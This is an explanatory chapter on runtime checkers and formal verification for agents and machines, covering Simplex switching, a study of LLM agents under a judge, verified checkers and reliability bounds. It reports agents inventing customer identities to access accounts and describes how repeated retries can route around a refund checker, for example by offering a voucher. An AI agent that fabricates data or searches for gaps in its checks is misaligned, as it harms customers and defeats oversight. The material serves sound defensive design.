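In the original Simplex design, the planner stayed off after an unsafe command until someone re-enabled it by hand. Returning control automatically is harder because the system can keep switching between the planner and the fallback controller. Suppose a car's planner regains control as soon as the checker would accept its next command. The fallback brakes until the car is just slow enough, the planner accelerates, the checker rejects the next command, and the fallback brakes again. This may never cause a collision, but it will make the car jerk repeatedly.

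Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, prevent this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. They demonstrate the method on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes that slow it at 1.6 m/s². The rover must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, with another 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between its sensors. Every 0.1 seconds, the checker predicts the effect of the planner's command and rejects it if the nearest obstacle would then be closer than

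0.2 + 0.01 + v²/(2 × 1.6) metres.

At top speed, this is 0.41 metres. The planner regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least

0.41 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.81 metres

away. The rover can cover at most 0.08 metres between checks, so even if the planner drives straight at the obstacle, the checker will have no reason to intervene for at least the next four steps. Replacing the 5 with a larger number would reduce switching further but keep the fallback in control for longer.

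After stopping the rover, the fallback picks a random safe direction, turns, and drives until the planner can take over. If it only braked, a rover that stopped 0.3 metres from an obstacle would never meet the 0.81-metre condition.

A fixed-distance rule doesn't depend on what the planner will do next. For a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues instead simulate the planner for several steps and return control to it only if the checker would accept every simulated command. A wrong prediction could cause an unnecessary switch, but it can't make the machine unsafe, because the checker still tests every real command.

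The artificial pancreas is unusual because its fallback can only switch off the insulin pump. It can't remove insulin already delivered, so the checker has to reject a dose early enough that switching off the pump would still keep blood glucose above 4 mmol/L. Glucose should also stay below 11 mmol/L, and leaving the pump off won't stop it from rising above that, so the planner eventually has to get control back. Phan and colleagues allow this if their simulation predicts no rejection within ten steps.

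### What a rejection costs in 100 tasks

An agent whose plan is rejected may find a permitted way to finish, or it may fail. Suppose an airline agent without a checker attempts 100 tasks. It completes 70, but breaks a rule in 12 of those and in 4 of the 30 it fails to complete. Its raw completion rate is 70%, and its safe success rate, which counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule, is 58%.

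Breaking a rule does not always cause harm. In 6 of the 16 tasks with a violation, the agent only skips an identity check on a genuine customer. The other 10 cost someone money. In another 2 tasks, the agent causes a loss that no rule covers, and these still count as safe successes. In total, 12 tasks are harmful.

The airline now adds a checker that blocks all 16 violations. After a rejection, the agent finds a permitted way to complete 3 of the 12 tasks it had completed by breaking a rule. The checker also wrongly blocks a permitted call in 6 of the 58 tasks that were going well. The agent recovers in 2 of these tasks and fails in 4. In one of the 4 failures, the customer misses a deadline for a free change and loses money.

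| Number of tasks | No checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 70 | 57 |
| Completed with no rule broken | 58 | 57 |
| Interrupted by a false rejection | 0 | 6 |
| Causing harm | 12 | 3 |

The checker intercepts every violation and prevents three-quarters of the harm, but the safe success rate falls by one point (58 − 4 + 3 = 57). If a better error message let the agent recover in 9 of the 12 tasks instead of 3, the rate would rise to 63%. The interception rate is 100% in both cases, so whether a checker raises the safe success rate depends heavily on how well the planner recovers.

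### The verifier tax study

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, recovered on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each model ran in three setups: by itself, with a planning step and a judge, and with a judge that also received the policy's safety rules. Three rounds of every combination gave 2,970 runs.

The judge was the same language model with a different prompt, so this was not a deterministic checker. When it rejected an action, the agent received its criticism and tried again. A separate program then searched the logs for violations. The table compares the agent alone with the agent and the judge that had the rules, as percentages of tasks:

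| Model and tasks | Completed, alone | Safe success, alone | Completed, with judge | Safe success, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The judge intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Yet the rate of safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, method and task type, and 5.3% in the other. The two versions with a judge used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone. Sah and colleagues call this extra computation the "verifier tax".

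The safe success rate (SSR) was already between 0% and 2.6% without a judge, and adding one never lowered it, so these results don't show that blocking actions ruins safe success, though they are often easy to misread that way. Dantas and colleagues list "Enforcement reduces SSR" as the study's claim, but give it their lowest rating for certainty.

Recovery rates after a rejection were also low, even counting every completed task as a recovery, including those where the agent broke a rule along the way. Sah and colleagues report rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero on retail tasks. The near-zero figure covers only rejections for breaking a safety rule, and GPT-OSS-20B had just three of these on retail tasks.

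A fairer comparison is with uninterrupted runs, in which the judge rejected nothing and no tool returned an error. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks in those runs, 18.7% when there was a rejection but no tool error, and 7.7% when there were both. Rejection alone thus made only a small difference, and agents failed about four tasks in five even without interruptions. Dantas and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that rejections put an agent in situations its training rarely covered, so that its mistakes multiply. The small difference between 21.3% and 18.7% gives this little support.

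### Invented customers

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on retail tasks involved made-up data. In one run without a judge, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for a user named John Doe with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this identity and gave the agent access to an account, and the benchmark gave the run full credit.

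A judge might not have helped. Under its published prompt, the judge must approve every tool that searches for a user, because the agent needs such a search to identify the customer. That rule covers the call in which the agent invented an identity. This may explain how the judge could intercept 94% of non-compliant proposals while the later audit found data violations in 93.7% of this model's retail runs.

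Dantas and colleagues conclude that agents invented identifiers because the judge had blocked the legitimate route. The study does not establish that the blocking came first, and its only detailed example comes from an agent that had not been blocked. Sah and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a deterministic remedy that rejects any identifier that does not appear earlier in the session. It would have to accept details from the customer's messages as well as from tool results, because otherwise customers could not log in.

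The audit may have been too strict. In one run that the paper presents as a model of safe recovery, the judge blocks a refund that the policy forbids, and the agent explains the policy and transfers the customer to staff. This was a GPT-OSS-20B airline run with the judge that had the rules, and the results table gives that combination a safe success rate of zero. Either the example came from outside the main experiment or the audit counted it as a violation.

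The study also used small models, so its results may not hold for stronger ones, which did far better on the same retail tasks when Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, however, because an 8-billion-parameter model with Agent-C also did far better in those tests. The two teams scored violations differently, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

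The plan checker SOTERIA gives the agent more help after a rejection by showing it the remaining steps of its plan, and Opus 4.6 had a much higher safe success rate with it on airline tasks. This result doesn't refute the verifier tax study, because the SOTERIA study used larger models, a newer version of the benchmark, a deterministic checker and its own rules. It also doesn't report how often an agent recovered after a rejection, which is needed to compare the two studies.

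### How retries become a search for gaps

Suppose a customer demands $160 back, and the rules again limit refunds to $100 per order. The checker rejects one refund of $160, then two refunds of $80 each, and returns the limit with each rejection. The agent then proposes a $160 voucher, which the checker accepts because the rule covers only refunds.

The agent did not need to intend any deception, since each proposal was a reasonable response to the previous error message. The checker blocks every attempt its rules cover, so if the customer's demand stays the same, only an attempt the rules don't cover can succeed. The more attempts the agent makes, the more likely it is to find one.

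The agents in the verifier tax study rarely searched like this. Fewer than 5% of rejections were followed by another in the same turn. In 28 cases the judge rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, which suggests that the agent was repeating a mistake. A more capable agent is more likely to vary its proposals. After the third rejection, Sah and colleagues let the last proposal through so that the run could continue. This is acceptable in an experiment, but in a real system it would let an agent bypass the checker by persisting.

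Builders can limit the search in several ways:

- Count attempts for the whole task and by their effect, so that a refund and a voucher for the same complaint share one limit. Starting a new conversation should not reset the count.
- When the attempts run out, stop or ask a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a version of this: a blocked action sends the agent to look for another approach, and repeated blocks eventually lead to a question for the user.
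- After a rejection, let the agent look things up freely but require approval for any other route to the same effect.
- Name the missing step in the error message if there is one, such as identifying the customer. If no permitted route exists, tell the agent to refuse or transfer the request.

Reviewers should also read the first action the checker accepts after a series of rejections, since it may be a good recovery or may reveal a missing rule.

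A planner that learns from its rejections can use what it learned in this search on later tasks. Phan and colleagues retrained their rover's planner while the fallback was driving, with a large penalty for each command that the checker would reject. When they then tested the planner without a checker, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs, compared with 100 before retraining, and reached its target in 970 runs instead of 865.

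In a separate experiment with a pendulum, some planners were trained on the fallback's command in place of each rejected command. These planners proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did.

Training with penalties made the rover safer because its checker directly tests whether the rover can still stop in time. But an airline agent trained to avoid rejections by the refund checker could reach the same low rejection rate by learning to offer vouchers instead of refunds.

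## Proving that the checker itself is correct

An agent that keeps varying its proposals can find a bug in the checker's code as well as a gap in its rules. Suppose the refund checker crashes whenever an order number contains an accented letter, and the gateway lets a call through if the checker returns no result. A refund request with such an order number would then bypass the $100 limit, even if the rule itself is correct.

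To rule out such failures, a builder has to establish five claims, and no single technique covers them all:

| Claim | Technique | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rules imply safety in the model | Theorem proving or model checking | Whether the model matches the world |
| The code implements the rules | Generating the code from a proved model, proving the code, or testing it against the model | The drivers that supply its inputs and, with testing, every input nobody tried |
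| The compiled program matches the code | A verified compiler | The compiler's unverified last steps and its assumptions about the processor |
| The checker answers in time | Timing analysis | Delays outside the checker, such as a slow sensor |
| Nothing else can corrupt the checker | Isolation by a verified operating-system kernel | Hardware faults and a wrong configuration |

For the first claim, a model checker examines every state of the model automatically, but only if there are few enough states. A theorem prover can cover infinitely many states, but people usually have to supply the key ideas. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents software for coordinating language-model agents, uses a model checker for systems up to size four and a machine-checked proof to extend the result to any size. The proof covers the abstract algorithm, and the paper leaves verifying the Rust program that implements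 it to future work.

### From a proved model to a checker

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, established the first three claims for a small robot, under assumptions about its sensors and motors. In their model, the robot drives towards an obstacle at distance d. It can choose any speed up to V, can stop instantly, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. It may drive only if

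d ≥ εV

because εV is the furthest it can travel before its next decision. With the real robot's top speed of 25 cm/s and an interval of 0.22 seconds, this distance is 5.5 cm.

The researchers used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the ACAS X study, to prove that the robot never reaches the obstacle. The proof relies on the invariant d ≥ v(ε − t), where v is the current speed and t is the time since the last decision. This means the robot always has enough room to keep moving at speed v for the rest of the interval. For models of this size, KeYmaera X can usually complete the proof automatically once someone supplies the invariant.

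The model leaves the choice of speed open, whereas a real planner proposes one particular speed. The checker has to decide whether the model allows it. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the test for this automatically. Their method starts with the statement that some run of the model leads from the state before the decision to the state after it. The theorem prover then transforms this statement step by step until only arithmetic is left. For the robot, with v⁺ as the proposed speed, the main part of the result is:

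(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0

The transformation comes with a proof that the model allows every decision that satisfies this formula, so programmers don't have to translate the rule by hand. An earlier version of ModelPlex produced long formulas, which the researchers shortened with unverified tools and then had to prove again. The 2016 version shortens them inside the theorem prover.

The formula is only as precise as the model. At 10 cm/s, the robot would need 2.2 cm until its next decision, but the checker requires 5.5 cm because the model calculates the distance from the robot's top speed. The safety proof does not reveal such false rejections.

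ModelPlex derives a second test, which compares the world with the model. After each interval, the checker tests whether no more than ε seconds have passed and the measured distance still satisfies the invariant. This test can fail if someone pushes the obstacle towards the robot, and the safety proof then no longer applies. The fallback brakes when the test fails, but it may be too late. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee a safe outcome only if the real motion deviates from the model by no more than a known limit.

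### From a formula to machine code

ModelPlex's formulas use real numbers, which a computer can't represent exactly. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives this as the reason a robot can't run the formulas directly without error.

VeriPhy replaces each number with an interval between two 32-bit integers, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If the distance is between 5.4 and 5.6 cm and the robot needs 5.5 cm, the result is unknown, and the checker rejects the proposal. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that whenever the interval calculation gives "true" or "false", exact arithmetic gives the same answer. The rounding had little effect because they measured distance in micrometres, and even the longest distance in their tests, 75 cm, fitted into 20 bits.

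VeriPhy then writes the checker in CakeML, a programming language whose developers have proved that its compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Combining the proofs gives a theorem about the machine code: the robot stays safe as long as the program reports no violation of the model. The theorem has several conditions:

- The program may stop if it runs out of memory, so something else has to brake the robot if the checker goes silent.
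- The sensor readings are exact. The real sensor could be wrong by 3 cm, so the team added a safety margin of about 3 cm.
- The drivers for the sensors and motors work. These are ordinary C and Python programs, and about 150 lines of formal assumptions describe what they and the planner's interface should do.
- The planner can't write to the checker's memory.

In a test on the real robot, a deliberately faulty planner accelerated to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The team also simulated obstacles that moved towards the robot. The checker correctly detected that the world no longer matched the model, but the paper is inconsistent about what happened next. According to the text, the fallback kept the robot safe in simulation, but a figure caption describes collisions caused by the environment.

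VeriPhy also produced checkers for a train and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work extended the approach to a wider range of models and to a ground robot that follows waypoints.

### A large prover and a small proof checker

KeYmaera X contains a lot of code for finding proofs, and its developers keep changing it. VeriPhy avoids having to trust all this code by separating the search for a proof from the check that it is valid. The search needs heuristics, but the check only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean have a small kernel for the same reason.

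Bohrer and colleagues had KeYmaera X write out its proofs as elementary steps, about 200,000 for the checkers in their paper. They then wrote a program that replays the steps and proved in Isabelle that it accepts only valid proofs. Replaying the steps inside Isabelle would have taken days, but a compiled version of the program checked the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds. This took about 7,000 new lines of Isabelle proof, in addition to 15,000 from earlier work.

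Users must still trust the cores of Isabelle and HOL4, a similar proof assistant, which have about 12,000 lines of code, and the definitions that the researchers translated by hand from one to the other. The replay also assumes that the proof's arithmetic facts are true, because solvers that can justify their answers were too slow. The parser that reads the proof is unverified, but the program prints the theorem it has checked, so a person can confirm that it is the intended one.

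A kernel lets people use proofs written by a language model. In *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write proofs about software tests and used Lean to check them. People still have to read the theorem itself.

### Deadlines and memory

VeriPhy doesn't prove that the checker meets its deadlines. Its program clears unused memory after every cycle to make the running time more predictable, and the second ModelPlex test detects a late cycle after it happens. However, the program waits for the planner's proposal before checking anything, so if the planner never sent one, the robot would continue at its last speed. A builder can prevent this by running the planner separately and switching to the fallback when time runs out.

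Timing analysis calculates an upper limit on a program's running time from its instructions and a model of the processor. This is easiest when the checker has no open-ended loops and doesn't request memory while running. Measured running times, such as those of the delivery robot's checker, are weaker evidence because a later check could take longer than any that was measured.

The last claim, that nothing else can corrupt the checker, depends on the operating system's kernel, which controls the memory each program can reach. If the kernel has a bug, a faulty planner could overwrite the checker. seL4, a small kernel that researchers have verified in Isabelle, withstood expert attacks in the DARPA programme described earlier. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) describes a design that runs CakeML programs on seL4, which keeps them separate. The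 researchers demonstrated the design in a drone's flight control system, although they had not yet verified the CakeML versions of their own programs.

A verified kernel such as seL4 can't correct a bad configuration. If an engineer gives the planner write access to the checker's memory, seL4 will let the planner change that memory. *Igloo* (2020), which presents a method for verifying distributed systems, describes a similar gap. Its proof assumes that each program starts with the correct network address for its neighbour, which a separate script or a person has to ensure.

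### Copilot

NASA's Copilot starts from a rule instead of a model of the machine. Goodloe, Scott and Perez, in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, explain that engineers describe each input as a stream, a sequence of samples over time, and write the rule as another stream. For example, a rule could raise an alarm if an aircraft has been too close to another in two consecutive samples:

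```
alarm = tooClose && ([False] ++ tooClose)
```

The expression `[False] ++` puts `False` at the front of the stream and delays it by one sample, so the alarm compares the current sample with the previous one. Copilot turns such rules into C code that runs in constant time and memory, which makes timing analysis much easier.

A second tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the C code behaves like the rule. It shows that the two start with the same values and that each step keeps them in agreement. It repeats this proof for every checker, so if Copilot's code generator has a bug, the proof should fail. The proof covers the code in the intermediate form of LLVM, a widely used compiler system, so the later steps to machine code must still be trusted. *HELIX* (2026), on verified compilation for control systems, also targets LLVM's intermediate form.

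Copilot lets engineers run the rule in an interpreter, test it in a simulation or prove selected properties of it, but they must establish for themselves that obeying the rule keeps the aircraft safe. VeriPhy begins by establishing that link between the rule and physical safety. Copilot's main advantage is that it works with existing flight software. A companion tool, Ogma, generates the code that connects a checker to the rest of the system, because a mistake in that code could cause the mission to fail.

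The team began in 2008 and took a long time to get from research to flight software. During the research years, they flew checkers on test aircraft but never argued to safety officials that a checker reduced an identified hazard. They rewrote most of the code because it had become hard to maintain after years of student projects. Goodloe and colleagues are now extending CopilotVerifier to explain why a checker is correct, since NASA's reviewers need more than a statement that the proof succeeded.

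### A reusable proof of Simplex

Simplex, in which a trusted controller takes over from an untrusted one, has the same structure in every machine, so researchers can prove much of its safety argument once. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, did this in the theorem prover PVS, treating the planner as a black box. Let S be the safety requirement, M the condition under which the planner keeps control, and G a condition from which the fallback can recover. The builder has to prove three statements:

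1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. While the planner is in control and the checker tests M at least every τ seconds, S stays true, and G is true whenever M is false.
3. If the fallback starts when G is true, S stays true for as long as it runs.

The framework then provides the proof that the whole system is always safe.

In the paper's example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop before a boundary. Suppose the boundary is 100 metres away, and the vehicle can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s². After 10 seconds at full acceleration, it is halfway there, travelling at 10 m/s, and needs the remaining 50 metres to stop. The paper's formula for the longest safe interval, the square root of the distance divided by the acceleration, also gives 10 seconds. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues discovered that they needed this limit.

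However, the printed formulas omit a necessary assumption. With these numbers, they would let the planner keep control of a vehicle that passes the starting point at 10 m/s, which could then travel 150 metres before the next check. A vehicle that starts from rest can't reach this state, but the printed second statement omits that fact and is false without it. The machine-checked files presumably contain the missing assumption, so a builder should reuse them instead of copying the paper's formulas.

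Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, extend the method to systems that return control to the planner. The builder then has to prove a fourth statement, that M is true when the fallback gives up control. In one of their examples, two drones fly towards each other at no more than Vmax, and the fallback moves one of them sideways with acceleration A. To keep them more than D apart, the fallback has to take over when the distance between them is no longer greater than

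D + 2Vmax(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 50 metres, Vmax = 20 m/s and A = 4 m/s², this distance is 290 metres if the checker runs every second and 254 metres if it runs every tenth of a second. The proof shows how much extra room infrequent checks require, but it covers only the model. An engineer still has to write the checker's code and show that it matches the model.

### Cedar's two implementations

The Cedar engine, which decides whether a policy allows a request, is part of the trusted base of every agent gateway that uses it. In *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues explain that AWS wrote the engine twice. One version is a short model in Lean, which people can read and prove theorems about. The other is the Rust program that customers use, which is much longer because it also contains optimisations, parsers and code for detailed error messages. The table gives the number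 of lines for the main parts:

| Part | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust production code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer, which decide requests | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator, which checks policies in advance | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser, which reads policies | none | none | 4,114 |

The team proved that the Lean authorizer combines "permit" and "forbid" policies as Cedar's rules require, and that the order of the policies makes no difference. The longest proof concerns the validator, which is important because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If an airline's rule forbids cancelling a booking that has flown segments, but its author misspells the name of that field, Cedar will skip the rule, and a general "permit" policy may then allow the cancellation. The validator can find this mistake beforehand by comparing each policy with a description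 of the available fields. The proof shows that a policy that passes will never cause such an error, provided that the requests and data match the description.

These theorems are about the Lean model. To check whether the Rust program behaves the same way, AWS uses differential testing, giving both versions millions of random policies and requests every day and comparing their answers. The team also tests properties of the Rust program directly, especially in parts with no Lean model, such as the parser.

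Work on the proofs revealed four bugs in the validator, and random testing revealed 21 in various components. Ten of the 21 were disagreements between the Lean model and the Rust program, and in some of these the Lean model was wrong. For example, it rejected a valid internet address that the Rust program accepted.

The tests also missed bugs, and Disselkoen and colleagues list nine. In the most worrying one, the Rust program incorrectly checked whether a user belonged to a group, and the random inputs never triggered the fault. A proof of the Rust program would have covered every input. The team considered this, but judged in 2024 that the tools for verifying Rust could not handle enough of the language or its standard library. They also decided against compiling the Lean model for production use, because the resulting C code would be hard to debug and a compiler bug could create security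 holes.

Those tools have since improved. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) is about applying one of them, Aeneas, to cryptographic programs. But according to Ng and colleagues, Cedar's production code is still a Rust program that AWS tests against the Lean model.

### Making random tests more useful

A program that generates test inputs can miss bugs even if it can produce every possible input. Ng and colleagues give the example of a generator that produces the number n with probability 1/2^(n+1). Half its outputs are 0, and a number of 30 or more appears about once in a billion tests. If a bug affects only users who belong to at least 30 groups, ten million tests have about a 1% chance of finding it.

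Cedar's tests had a milder version of this problem. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions in the generated policies were just "true" or "false", and such conditions tested very little of the engine. The team added another generator that reduced this share to 9.7%. The original generator took about six months to write and was about 5,400 lines long, and developers have had to keep updating it as Cedar changes.

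Ng and colleagues presented Basalt, a Lean library for proving how often a generator produces useful inputs. They used it with a tool that derived new generators from a formal description of valid Cedar policies. This let them prove, for example, that at least 27% of the generated data descriptions allow more than one combination of user type, action and resource type, whenever such descriptions are possible. This makes the tests more likely to reach complicated cases, but it doesn't prove that the Rust program is correct.

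### Bugs in verified systems

Verified software can fail when it depends on something that nobody verified. *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in Distributed Systems* (2017) summarises a study by Fonseca and colleagues, who found critical bugs in several verified distributed systems. Some could crash the system or return wrong results, which the proofs were supposed to rule out. A common cause was a false assumption in the proof about the network, a library or the operating system. An agent's checker could fail in this way if its proof assumed that every call was in the log before the next one arrived, but the operating system delayed writing to the log.

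*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found a similar pattern in CompCert, a verified C compiler. The bugs were all in the specification or in code outside the proof. Two were in the rules for interpreting the source program, a few concerned the meaning of processor instructions, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the instructions. CompCert has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, so the proof was clearly worthwhile, but a builder should test the unverified parts especially hard.

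Proofs that no machine has checked are less reliable than those a machine has. EPaxos, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, came with a formal specification and a handwritten safety proof, but researchers found a safety bug in the protocol several years later, according to *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021). The paper also notes that a machine-checked proof of a large protocol may take several months, even for people who understand well why the protocol works.

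The verification tool can also be faulty. Ng and colleagues used random tests on Strata, a system for proving properties of programs, and found 37 bugs, nine of them in its specifications. One particularly dangerous bug made Strata silently drop some of the statements it was supposed to prove when a program contained two consecutive branches of a certain kind. Strata could then have reported success for a program with an unproved safety condition. A builder can look for such faults by putting a known error into the checker and confirming that the proof then fails.

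## Calculating how much error remains

Even a verified checker may contain a fault, for example in a driver that nobody proved correct. Anyone who wants to rely on the checker therefore needs to estimate how often an unsafe action will still take effect.

### Requests that defeat both components

Suppose an airline's agent proposes a forbidden action on one request in 1,000, and the checker would miss a forbidden action on one request in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both would happen on one request in a million.

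But the agent and the checker may fail on the same requests. Suppose 0.2% of requests concern bookings shared between two airlines. The agent gets half of these wrong because the policy is confusing, and the checker would miss half the mistakes because the partner airline updates its records late. If neither component fails on any other request, each fails on one request in 1,000 overall. Both fail together on 0.2% × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. That is 500 times the one in 1,000,000 found by multiplying the two overall rates.

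With p as the planner's failure rate and r as the checker's, the general formula is:

P(both fail) = p × r + Cov

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two failure rates rise and fall together from one kind of request to another. In the example, it accounts for nearly all of the 0.05%. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite careful experiments showing that engineers can't assume separately developed programs fail independently. They also say that engineers seldom know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

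### A bound that needs no covariance

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by using the checker's probability of non-perfection, which is the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Engineers only had to show that it would fail on at most one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needed to shut down. A second, hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, and it was simple enough that its design might have no faults.

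The same reasoning works for a planner and a checker. Let p be the planner's probability of failure on demand, here the chance that it proposes an unsafe action on a randomly chosen request. Let q be the checker's probability of non-perfection.

1. An unsafe action takes effect only if the planner proposes it and the checker accepts it.
2. A perfect checker never accepts an unsafe action. The system can therefore fail only if the planner fails and the checker is imperfect.
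3. If p is known, learning that the checker contains a fault says nothing about whether the planner will fail on this particular request. The probability that the planner fails and the checker is imperfect is therefore p × q.

This gives the bound:

P(system fails on a request) ≤ p × q

If the planner fails on one request in 1,000 and the checker has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, the system fails on at most one request in 100,000.

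Multiplying is valid because a fault is a property of the whole program, so whether it exists doesn't depend on the next request. The checker that misses mistakes on shared bookings counts as imperfect. The bound is pessimistic because it treats a checker with one obscure fault as if it missed every unsafe proposal.

Today's agents fail far more often than one time in 1,000. When He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 without a checker, it broke a rule in 18% of airline tasks. If q is 1%, the bound for such an agent is 0.18%, or about one task in 560.

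Any one program either has a fault or doesn't, so to define a probability, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, imagine an urn holding every program that comparable teams could have written for the same task with the same methods. The probability of non-perfection is the chance of drawing a faulty one. It can be high. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, only 6 of 27 programs for the same problem got through extensive testing without a failure, which suggests a probability of at least 78% for ordinary programming.

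For a simple component that engineers have analysed thoroughly, Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, and use 1 in 100 in their own example to be cautious.

### Faults that the planner and checker share

"Perfect" means more here than "proved correct", because a proved checker can still enforce a wrong rule. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for mistakes that affect both components, such as a misunderstood requirement or a faulty shared sensor:

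P(system fails on a request) ≤ C + p × q

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, partly because British assessors commonly reject claims below about that level. The bound in the example then doubles to 2 in 100,000. Reducing p and q to 1 in 10,000 each would cut their product to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total just above 1 in 100,000.

Such a shared mistake stopped two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps issued the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device also monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged when a fuel computer should count as healthy, and that mistake disabled both the pumping and the warning.

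C could plausibly be 1 in 100,000 for a checker that keeps a drone inside a fixed boundary. That value is much harder to defend for a checker that enforces an airline's whole cancellation policy, since even SOTERIA's carefully reviewed formulas were looser than the policy in several places.

The bound also requires that no action bypass the checker, that the fallback be safe, and that p come from the kind of requests the system will receive. The claim of perfection applies only to one setting. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfect software as software that will never fail in a specific operating environment. An airline changes that environment when it starts selling a new type of ticket.

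### When a false rejection does harm

In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor on board treated any roll rate that high as implausible and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The monitor reset the connection, which blanked the displays.

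To include such harm, Littlewood and Rushby calculate the total risk per hour:

risk ≤ c₁(M₁ + F₁q₁) + c₂(M₂ + F₂q₂)

The first half covers false acceptances, where c₁ is the cost of each one, F₁ is how often the planner proposes something unsafe, and q₁ is the chance that the checker has a fault that could let an unsafe proposal through. The second half covers false rejections, where c₂ is the cost of each one, q₂ is the chance that the checker has a fault that causes them, and F₂ is how often a checker with such a fault makes them. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of failures caused by shared parts such as sensors.

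For example, a car's planner might make an unsafe proposal once in 1,000 hours. Its checker might have a 1% chance of having a fault that lets unsafe proposals through, and a 1% chance of having one that makes the car brake needlessly once in 100 hours. If we ignore the parts that the planner and checker share, the expected rates are one missed danger in 100,000 hours and one needless stop in 10,000 hours. If a needless stop does a tenth as much harm on average as a missed danger, the two contribute equally to the risk. Improving the planner would reduce only the risk from missed dangers.

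The monitor on Flight 903 would not count as faulty in this calculation, because it did what its rule required. Littlewood and Rushby say that how well a rule fits the danger varies from one occasion to the next, so engineers should measure how often it fails to fit as an ordinary failure rate. The same goes for false rejections caused by a cautious safety margin.

### Two checkers over 100,000 requests

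An airline's planner makes an unsafe proposal on one request in 1,000, so the airline can expect about 100 in 100,000 requests. The airline can choose between two checkers. The first has a 1% chance of missing each unsafe proposal, independently of the others. The second has a 1% chance of containing a fault and is otherwise perfect.

| | Misses 1% at random | 1% chance of any fault |
|---|---|---|
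| Expected failures in 100,000 requests | 1 | at most 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100,000 requests | 63% | at most 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000,000 requests | 99.995% | at most 1% |
| Failures in 100,000 requests if there is a fault | not applicable | up to about 100 |

The 63% is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000. The chance that the first checker fails keeps growing because every unsafe proposal is another chance to fail. Whether the second checker is perfect was settled when the programmers wrote it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the probability of perfection is therefore a lower limit on the chance of getting through a period of any length without a failure.

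If the second checker has a fault, it can make the same mistake every time a request triggers that fault. An airline that can afford an occasional wrong refund but not 100 of them might reasonably prefer the first checker. Every copy of the second checker would also have the same fault. If 50 airlines install it, the chance that any of them has a failure is still at most 1%, but all 50 could have failures at once.

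The 1% limit covers only the checker's own faults. If an out-of-date record lets through an unsafe action on one request in a million, the chance of at least one such failure in 100,000 requests is about 10%, whichever checker the airline uses.

### Doubts about the figures themselves

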